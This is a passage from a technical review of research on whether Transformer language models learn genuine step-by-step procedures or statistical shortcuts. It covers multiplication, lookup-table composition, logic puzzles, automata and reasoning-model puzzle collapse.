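Dziri and colleagues also examined where the mistakes occurred by sorting the nodes in each graph into four categories. The table illustrates these categories with a model that writes 7 × 9 = 53 while calculating 7 × 49.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | the value and everything before it are right | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| Local error | the inputs are right but the step is wrong | 7 × 9 = 53 |
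| Propagation error | the step is right but an input is wrong | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Restoration error | the value is right but the step is wrong | 8 + 5 = 14 |

Nearly all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but this share fell towards zero in the deeper layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised single steps but could not combine them.

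Error accumulation could also explain the same figures. In a propagation error, the model performs a step correctly on a value that was already wrong. If most wrong values were propagation errors, the models were usually applying the right operation and passing on earlier mistakes. A model that relied on matching familiar pieces should instead make many local errors at unfamiliar steps.

Restoration errors, in which a model writes a correct value that does not follow from its own previous steps, are better evidence that the models did not follow the correct procedure. These errors were common in the puzzles and the list task but rare in multiplication. Even in multiplication, though, 82.3% of the correct final answers to 4 × 2-digit problems, a size that the scratchpad training had not covered, came with at least one mistake in the steps. Because accuracy beyond the trained sizes was poor,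 this percentage may be based on few answers.

Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised many products from pre-training, where questions with answers are more common than worked steps. This seems more plausible for small products than for a typical product of a four-digit and a two-digit number, since there are 810,000 such pairs. The models may instead have computed parts of the answer internally and made little use of the steps they wrote. Either way, a correct answer in this setting is weak evidence that a model used the procedure it wrote down.

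This also weakens the subgraph comparison, which assumes that the model reached its answer through the written steps. If it did not, the frequency of those steps in the training data cannot explain why the answer was correct.

### Small errors over many steps

A model may have the right procedure and still fail on long problems. Dziri and colleagues prove two propositions about this, one for wide calculations and one for deep ones.

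In the wide case, a problem requires n separate steps whose results the model then combines without error. Each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, so the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The final answer can also be right by luck, if a different set of results happens to combine into the same answer. If the chance of this is below c, then

P(correct) < (1 − ε)ⁿ + c × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

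Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error and a wrong step never leads to a correct answer by luck. After 100 steps, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. The proposition applies to long multiplication, which multiplies one number by each digit of the other and then adds the results.

In the deep case, each step starts from the result of the previous one, as in the list task. Let s(n) be the chance that the result is correct after n steps. A correct result stays correct with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong result becomes correct again with probability at most c:

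s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n−1) + c × (1 − s(n−1))

As n grows, this upper limit approaches c / (c + ε). With a 1% chance of error and a 0.1% chance of recovery, it approaches 9%.

The outcome depends heavily on c, the chance of recovery. If a model corrected a tenth of its wrong results at each step, the limit would be 0.10 / 0.11, or 91%, however long the problem was. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is normally much smaller than ε, because a wrong number rarely leads back to the right one by chance. That is reasonable for a model that never checks its work, but a model that looks for mistakes could correct them more often than chance would.

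Dziri and colleagues say that the propositions hold for any system that performs the steps well but imperfectly, which would include a person with pencil and paper. The propositions therefore cannot show that Transformers have learned the wrong rule, but they offer an explanation of failure that does not require one.

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the program for column addition and fine-tuned it to quote and follow each line, using only 100 examples with up to five digits. It then added 12-digit numbers with more than 95% accuracy. When it failed, it still chose the right rule at every step but sometimes mishandled a basic operation, for example by removing two digits from a list instead of one. These errors became more frequent as the numbers got longer.

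### Telling the explanations apart

Random slips alone cannot explain why the fine-tuned GPT-3 was nearly perfect at multiplying 3 × 3 digits but scored 2% on 4 × 3 digits. If they were the only problem, accuracy should decline gradually as problems grow, without any special drop at the edge of the training range. Multiplying 3 × 3 digits takes nine one-digit products, and 4 × 3 digits takes twelve. By a rough calculation, a model that scored 90% on the smaller problems because of random slips should score about 0.90^(12/9), or 87%, on the larger ones.

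Path matching can explain the sudden failure, but so can other problems that begin at the edge of the training range. For example, the product of a four-digit and a three-digit number usually has seven digits, and GPT-3's fine-tuning data included no seven-digit answers. A model that had learned to calculate each digit but not to extend the answer by one place would fail just as suddenly.

Other experiments show failures on long problems without any sign of a shortcut. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers supplied all the knowledge and the complete plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but the chance that it had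 made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

Sinha and colleagues also found that the chance of error does not stay constant. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, and its accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Earlier mistakes apparently made later ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text also lowered accuracy by itself. Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. One of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

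The propositions assume a fixed chance of error, so they can be too optimistic for models whose mistakes affect their later output. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the same arithmetic is usually too pessimistic when critics apply it to every token a model writes. Only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and the rest are easy to predict. If only nine tokens in a 100-token text carried a 1% risk of error, the chance of a flawless text would be 91%, compared with 37% if every token did. The paper synthesises other studies rather than reporting an experiment, and its argument probably applies less to arithmetic, where a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

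The assumption that mistakes go uncorrected matters even more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a language model for each move separately, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as faulty formatting, and repeated the request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. The system made all the moves without error.

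If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the chance that the correct one wins the vote is

1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ )

If each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of error and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million steps. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is then about 99%. With only one attempt per step, the run would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. The calculation assumes that repeated attempts are independent, and the researchers had to divide the task into steps beforehand.

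Voting can remove only mistakes that vary between attempts. As Meyerson and colleagues point out, the method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the correct one at any step. If a shortcut led the model to the same wrong answer most of the time, requiring a larger lead would make that answer more certain to win. Repeating each problem many times could help separate the two explanations, since random slips should produce scattered answers and a shortcut should keep producing the same one. The four error categories cannot separate them because they record where a mistake entered the calculation, but not whether the model would repeat it.

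## Two-step lookup tasks, where the limit of pattern matching can be computed

Multiplication is hard to use as a test of path matching because a model can also get the right product in other ways, such as recalling a stored answer or using the regularities of place value. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* replaces arithmetic with random lookup tables, which leave a model little to exploit except input fragments that behave alike in the training data. The researchers can then compute, before testing a model, which new inputs a pattern matcher could answer.

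In the main task, each input has three tokens and the answer is f2(f1(x1, x2), x3). The function f1 maps the first two tokens to a hidden intermediate result, and f2 maps that result and the third token to the answer. Both functions are random lookup tables, and the training data contains only the inputs and the final answers.

### Inside and outside coverage

Two input fragments are *functionally equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in every context they share. A fragment's context is the rest of the input, and a higher k requires more evidence of equivalence.

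Suppose the training data contain only the six answers in this table. The question marks are new inputs, and the dashes are inputs that do not matter here.

| First two tokens | Third token P | Third token Q | Third token R | Third token S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 7 | 2 | 9 | – |
| C D | 7 | 2 | ? | – |
| E F | – | – | ? | 4 |

The pairs A B and C D share two contexts, P and Q, and give the same answer in both, so they are equivalent for k = 2. Replacing C D with A B turns the new input C D R into the training example A B R, which has the answer 9. *Coverage* is the set of all inputs that such swaps, or chains of them, can connect to a training example, so it includes C D R.

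E F R is outside coverage. E F occurs only with S, and neither of the other pairs occurs with S, so the data don't show which pair it resembles. All three pairs might still have the same intermediate result, in which case the correct answer would again be 9. Both steps would then have appeared in training, f1(E, F) in the example E F S and the required entry of f2 in A B R. A test that checks only whether each step appeared in training would then class E F R as familiar. Adding E F P, with the answer 7, to the training data would bring E F R inside coverage for k = 1.

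### More shared contexts, better answers

The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch. In the central experiment, the model had 96 million parameters and learned from 10,000 examples built from a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The examples used only 70% of the entries in each table. Those entries allow about 61,000 different inputs.

On questions outside coverage, the model got about 1 in 50 right however long it trained, the same as guessing. This is limited evidence about its ability to generalise, because every question in that test depended on a random table entry that never appeared in training, and no learner could have worked out that entry.

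When one shared context counted as sufficient evidence (k = 1), even 5,000 examples were enough to cover every test question whose steps had appeared in training. The researchers also found the largest k at which each question stayed inside coverage. The model learned questions with a high k much sooner, while accuracy on those with a low k improved late, even when training ran for 50,000 passes through the data.

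A rough calculation suggests why a single shared context is weak evidence. With 10,000 examples, two pairs that have the same intermediate result share about one context on average. Two unrelated pairs agree in a given shared context about 1 time in 50, but there are far more unrelated pairs than equivalent ones, so roughly a third of the pairs that agree in every context they share would do so by coincidence. Requiring two shared contexts removes nearly all of these false matches.

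This evidence is stronger than the counts of familiar subgraphs in the multiplication study because k depends only on the training data, not on the model's output. Frequency could still explain part of the pattern, because pairs that occur in more training examples tend to share more contexts with other pairs, and the model has also had more practice with them.

The researchers also found that pairs with the same intermediate result produced similar activity inside the model. The more evidence the data gave that the pairs were equivalent, the more similar the activity was. When the researchers replaced this activity with activity from an input with a different intermediate result, the model shifted towards that other input's answer. The model had apparently computed the intermediate result without being shown it, and was using it to find the answer. This is close to the intended procedure,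 so pattern matching in this sense is not necessarily a shortcut.

### How much data the task requires

The researchers prove how many examples a learner needs if it relies on coverage alone. With n tokens, the number required to answer every new combination of seen steps grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. The measured exponent for the 96-million-parameter model was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as many examples.

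The exponent changed little with model size, from 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters to 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. The researchers conclude that the requirement depends more on the structure of the data than on the size of the model. The exponent varied a little more on a task that combines two separate intermediate results, falling from 2.47 for the smallest model to 2.17 for the largest.

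In these measurements, a dataset counted as large enough only if the model reached 99% test accuracy within 100 passes after reaching 99% on its training data. With a longer time limit, less data might have been enough.

### One token acting through two paths

In another version of the task, the second token acts twice, once through f1 and once directly in f2:

f2(f1(x1, x2), x2, x3)

Now A B and C D may have the same intermediate result and still give different answers, because B and D also enter f2 directly. Only pairs with the same second token can safely replace each other. The researchers call this problem *path ambiguity*.

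GPT-2 solved the ordinary version of the task almost perfectly with 20,000 examples, but it did not solve the version with two paths even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba, an architecture without attention layers, failed in a similar way. After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96% accuracy, but it still represented the same intermediate result differently depending on the second token.

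Part of the difficulty comes from the data. In the ordinary task, each pair shares its intermediate result with about 34 others, but on average fewer than one of those also has the same second token. Since f2 is random, seeing the answer for one second token doesn't help predict the answer for another. Keeping separate representations for each second token is therefore a reasonable way to solve this task, although it would be wasteful if f2 followed a general rule.

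Chain of thought slows this growth in the number of examples needed. When the researchers trained models to write the intermediate results before the answer, the exponent for a three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens required about 3.4 times as many examples instead of 6 times. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, as one would expect if writing out the steps turns a long problem into a series of short ones.

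Models that used a chain of thought still fell short of perfect accuracy on the two-path task under conditions where they solved the ordinary task. Writing down the intermediate result leaves the original tokens visible, so a model can continue to treat A B and C B as separate cases after writing the same result for both.

### What random tables leave out

Random tables suit this experiment because they lack the regularities of most real tasks. In multiplication, 3 × 7 equals 7 × 3, so learning one product also gives the other. Multiplication also uses the same table of one-digit products in every column, whereas f1 and f2 are unrelated. The researchers name both kinds of regularity as ways to generalise beyond coverage.

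Coverage therefore limits what a learner can do by swapping equivalent fragments, but it does not limit a learner that discovers such rules. The definition also requires inputs of a fixed length, so it cannot directly explain why models that can multiply three-digit numbers fail on four-digit ones. The researchers suggest that reliance on pattern matching may explain why language models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", and why they struggle with planning. They did not test either suggestion.

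### Logic puzzles with the same rules and different statistics

In logic puzzles, the same operation solves every step, which is one of the regularities that random tables lack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, gave BERT puzzles with facts such as "Alice is happy" and rules such as "if happy and tired, then quiet". The model had to predict whether a further statement followed. Each puzzle used between 5 and 30 adjectives and needed at most six steps.

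BERT can represent the correct procedure. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that each layer applied every rule whose conditions were already met, and this version solved all puzzles of up to ten steps. They then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles generated in two ways. The "rules first" method draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "labels first" method assigns true or false to each statement and then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both methods can produce any puzzle in the set, but with different probabilities.

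| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Error accumulation alone cannot explain this table. Puzzles with the same number of steps were easy or hard depending on how the researchers generated them, and the model trained on "labels first" puzzles did worse on two-step puzzles from the other method than on six-step ones. Training on both kinds did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% on new six-step puzzles of those kinds, but 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the "labels first" method.

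Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT had learned statistical features of the puzzles, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so statements in puzzles with many rules are more likely to follow. Among the "rules first" puzzles, the answer was "true" about half the time when there were 38 rules and 92.7% of the time when there were 80. This correlation comes from logic, whereas the correlations in the language inference datasets came from the habits of the paid workers who wrote the examples.

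Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue by building a balanced "rules first" dataset, in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. On six-step puzzles, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% on the original data to 88.3% on the balanced data. The researchers say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. But a model trained on the balanced data also did worse on balanced puzzles (94.4%) than on the original ones (97.0%), so the balanced puzzles were probably harder anyway. Reliance on the number of rules may account for about 5 points of the original model's 7-point drop.

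Training on balanced data raised accuracy on six-step "labels first" puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. By the retraining check, the number of rules was therefore a cause of the failure, but balancing the data recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

Other cues remain, such as the number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule, and removing several at once quickly leads to discarding most of the puzzles. For one combination of facts and conditions, 97.5% of the answers were "true". Balancing those puzzles means keeping the 2.5% whose answer is "false" and an equal number whose answer is "true", which leaves only one puzzle in 20. When the researchers also fixed the number of rules, only one in 56 was left.

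### Removing the correlations in pairs

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, tried a more efficient way to remove these cues. They gave each puzzle a near-copy with the opposite answer instead of discarding puzzles. To make a statement unprovable, for example, they might delete a rule that the proof needs and add another with the same conclusion but conditions that cannot be met. The number of rules stays the same, so a model cannot use it to tell the two puzzles apart.

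In the "rules first" data, this reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. The correlation between the answer and how often the queried statement appears in the puzzle fell from 0.431 to 0.078. Some cues remained, though weaker, and a network might still use combinations of them.

Vompa and Tammet also let every part of a puzzle attend to every other part, whereas a standard language model attends only to earlier text. They trained the model to produce both a written proof and a direct answer, and prevented each output from attending to the other. The table shows the accuracy of direct answers on puzzles of up to six steps, after training only on "rules first" puzzles.

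| Model | New "rules first" puzzles | "Labels first" puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, ordinary training | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Paired puzzles only | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| Full attention and written proofs | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| All three changes | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| All three changes, 32 layers | 100.0% | 99.6% |

Training on paired puzzles alone removed most of the model's success on the familiar kind of puzzle and hardly helped on the other kind. The model had evidently depended on the statistical cues, and without them it could not learn the intended procedure from the answers alone.

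Most of the improvement came from full attention and written proofs, even with the correlations still in the data. Paired puzzles then added a few more points, but they also double the amount of training data, so Vompa and Tammet repeated the comparison with equal amounts. Accuracy on "labels first" puzzles still rose from 76.9% to 85.1%, averaged over three runs. The correlations were therefore only part of the problem in these models, because final answers also gave too little guidance about the steps.

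Extra layers helped only when the model also learned to write proofs. Without training on proofs, a 32-layer model scored 61.6% on the "labels first" puzzles. With it, direct answers eventually matched chain of thought on puzzles of up to six steps. On puzzles of seven to twelve steps, which were longer than any in training, chain of thought remained better in five of six tests, even with 128 layers. On "labels first" puzzles with no more adjectives than in training, chain of thought scored 98.3%, compared with 93.2% for direct answers.

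These small models were trained only on symbolic puzzles, and their input marked which tokens were facts, conditions and conclusions. The results show that a Transformer can learn a procedure that still works when the statistics of the puzzles change, but not that the same training would work on ordinary language, where it is much harder to produce a near-copy with the opposite answer.

### A "shortcut" that can be exact

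Vompa and Tammet also found signs that their models sometimes solved a puzzle in fewer layers than it had steps. When every rule had a single condition, the correct answer often emerged early, as if the model had first combined "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", which is logically valid, and only then used the facts.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call such a method a shortcut, but in a different sense. An *automaton* is a system with a limited number of states that updates its state after each input. A light switch with the inputs "toggle" and "leave alone" is a simple example. The obvious way to find an automaton's final state is to follow the inputs one at a time. Their shortcut is a network that gets the same result with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the number of inputs. It must be correct for every sequence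 of the given length, so "parallel solution" would be a clearer name.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a network can always simulate a finite automaton in parallel. The network can combine neighbouring inputs into a single effect, then combine those effects in pairs until one remains. For 100 inputs this takes seven rounds, because each round doubles the number of inputs an effect covers and 2⁷ is 128. Many automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough to track whether the light switch is on, because attention can count the toggles and the rest of the layer can check whether the count is odd or even.

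A small number of layers is therefore no evidence that a Transformer has learned the wrong rule. Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences for every automaton, though training was unstable and many runs did worse.

The learned solutions were less general than the exact ones. In the light-switch data, each input was a toggle half the time, so nearly every sequence of 100 contained between 35 and 65 toggles. A network that counts them has to learn which counts are odd and which are even, but its training data contains almost no sequences with 10 or 90 toggles. Accuracy fell when the researchers made toggles rarer or more common, and the errors occurred at the unusual counts. The networks also failed on sequences longer than those in training.

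In these cases, a parallel solution was also a shortcut in the usual sense. The cause was an incomplete table of odd and even counts, not a misleading cue in the data. When Liu and colleagues trained a Transformer to write down each state in turn and favour recent text, it followed the switch step by step and kept perfect accuracy on unusual counts and longer sequences.

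## Later multiplication studies and reasoning models

Dziri and colleagues' experiments left two failures to explain. The fine-tuned GPT-3's accuracy dropped suddenly just beyond the sizes it had trained on, and GPT-2 XL could not multiply even new three-digit numbers. Later studies have done much more to explain GPT-2 XL's failure than GPT-3's.

### Taking the written steps away

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught multiplication to GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters. They first trained it to write out the steps of long multiplication before its answer. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number in reverse order. They then kept training it while deleting these steps from the examples, a few tokens at a time from the left, until only the question and answer remained.

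Each deletion changed the task abruptly, which made training unstable. To smooth the change, the researchers reset the optimiser's running statistics after each deletion and occasionally removed a few tokens ahead of schedule. The table shows the percentage of products each model got completely right.

| Model | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, writing out the steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
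| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| MathGLM-2B, trained on answers only | 95 | 90 | – | – |
| GPT-4, shown five examples with steps | 77 | 44 | 3 | 0 |

Memorisation cannot explain the third row. The model trained on 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so it must have learned something that works for nearly any pair of that length.

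However, the test problems always had as many digits as the training problems, so the experiment is an i.i.d. test and does not show whether a model trained on nine-digit numbers could multiply ten-digit ones. It shows that a small Transformer can learn to multiply without writing out intermediate steps, but it does not explain GPT-3's sudden drop beyond its training range.

### The missing middle digits

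In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of the smallest model for which this training method works, a Transformer with two layers and four attention heads. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. When they gradually removed the steps, it got 100% of new products right. The same architecture trained only on answers got about 1% right, although 81% of its digits were correct. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not help, nor did using 12 layers.

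To see why some digits are harder, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. Column k of the product then has the total

total(k) = carry from column k − 1 + sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k

The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. The columns for 8331 × 5015, one of the paper's examples, work out as follows.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit |
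|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 41,779,965. The model trained only on answers learned columns 0, 1 and 7 quickly and column 2 later, but it never learned columns 3 to 6.

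In the successful model, each head in the first layer attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about that pair at an earlier position in the text. When the model writes a digit of the answer, the second layer collects the stored pairs needed for that digit. Bai and colleagues also changed single digits in the question and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed model, some digits that should have affected the middle of the answer did not. A linear formula could recover the column totals from the successful model's internal activity, but was much less accurate for the failed model.

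The researchers therefore added a second training target, which required two attention heads to carry enough information to predict each column's total. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps.

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum, a state that small adjustments cannot improve, because the model misses the long-range dependencies between digits. This explanation differs from shortcut learning. A model that has learned a shortcut passes the i.i.d. test, whereas this model got about 99% of its training problems wrong. Gradient starvation does not fit well either. The model did learn the easy digits first, but it could not make progress on the middle digits even though they were still producing gradients.

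Distance is less clearly the obstacle, since the whole problem is only about 20 tokens long. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the dependency is long only because the digits are written in a single line. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. That layout builds much of long multiplication into the input, so the result is weak evidence about what Transformers can learn without it. But it agrees with the addition experiments, in which information about digit positions made a large difference.

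Besides drawing attention to distant digits, the auxiliary loss gives the model the intermediate results of the correct procedure, as do Deng and colleagues' written steps. A simpler reading of both studies is that final answers give too little guidance about the steps, as Vompa and Tammet found with logic puzzles. The word "can't" is also too strong, since MathGLM-2B reached 95% accuracy on four-digit numbers when trained on answers alone.

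### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Bai and colleagues' model learned something close to long multiplication because researchers guided it towards that method, whereas ordinary language models pick up arithmetic from general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such ordinary models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They kept every number small enough to be a single token, which for Llama3-8B means at most 1,000.

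To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers ran it on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity from another problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. The components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

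They tested the idea by switching off all neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched the type's pattern, and by less on other problems. In a model with public training checkpoints, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers when the model first became good at arithmetic, so they had not replaced an earlier, better method.

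Whether such a collection of rules is a shortcut depends on what the rules do together. Some hold for numbers of any size, such as the rule that an even number minus an even number is even. Rules can also combine to give an exact answer. If one rule places the result of 226 − 68 between 150 and 159 and another gives its last digit as 8, the answer must be 158. A complete enough collection would be a correct, if unusual, way to subtract within the range the rules cover.

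A rule about results between 150 and 180 does not help with larger numbers, as in 5,226 − 1,068, whereas column subtraction works at any length. A collection of such rules that is accurate up to 1,000 and fails above it would be a shortcut relative to a test on longer numbers. This study tested only the smaller range, so it identifies the kind of rule that could fail in this way but does not show that it does.

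The errors within that range seem to come from imprecision rather than a misleading cue. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

The analysis also depends on the researchers' choice of categories. They matched a neuron to a heuristic if there was enough overlap between the problems that activated the neuron most strongly and those the heuristic predicted, so the match could be quite loose. A model that processes 226 as one token also has no easy way to line up columns of digits, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently.

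### Four puzzles and an accuracy collapse

Since late 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to correct results. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested how far this extends the length of problem a model can handle. They chose puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

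- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of n disks to another peg, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

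"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of different sizes. It also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek without the long chain of thought. Models usually made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. The versions without the long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

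The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most were well below the length limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference to where they failed.

Random errors at a constant rate per move would not produce this collapse. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If its success rate there was 97%, the same error rate would still give a success rate of about 78% on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves.

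Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10 disks. Yet the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with exactly the 1,023 moves that solve 10 disks. The model was failing at moves it could make in a smaller puzzle, so the number of steps already taken cannot be the whole cause.

Claude also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have had little chance to learn them. This would fit the idea that models depend on familiar patterns, but the researchers could not check it because they had no access to the training data.

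### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, because a boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across under these rules. Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. They later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, and they note that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a version that can be solved.

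*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle takes 197 crossings, but they repeat an easy pattern in which two pairs cross, one pair returns, and every actor stays with their own agent. A long solution alone did not make the model fail when it could keep repeating the same simple move.

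Lawsen's other main objection is that the longer solutions do not fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before this limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

This objection explains some missing moves but not wrong ones. In a reply added to their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection more directly by asking for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks, often moving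 disks back and forth without reaching a solution.

Yet Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the 20-disk puzzle by requesting one move at a time and taking votes. Some combination of smaller steps and error correction evidently removes the collapse, so the collapse does not reflect a fixed limit on the length of solutions a language model can help produce.

Lawsen also objects that the argument from error accumulation assumes a model cannot notice a problem and adapt. Shojaee and colleagues looked at another source of error, the random choice models normally make among likely tokens. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when this randomness was switched off. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with the randomness on. The errors therefore did not come only from unlucky token choices, although a model without randomness can still make different mistakes at different steps.

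### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They answered with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a small number of trials. Lawsen takes this as evidence that the models understand the solution. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one from memory.

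Cognitive scientists would describe the disagreement as one about *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does on a particular test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that superficial constraints can keep a system from showing what it knows, and that people and machines should be compared under the same constraints. The paper is about image classification, but the point applies here too, since many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would fail to recite 255 moves from memory.

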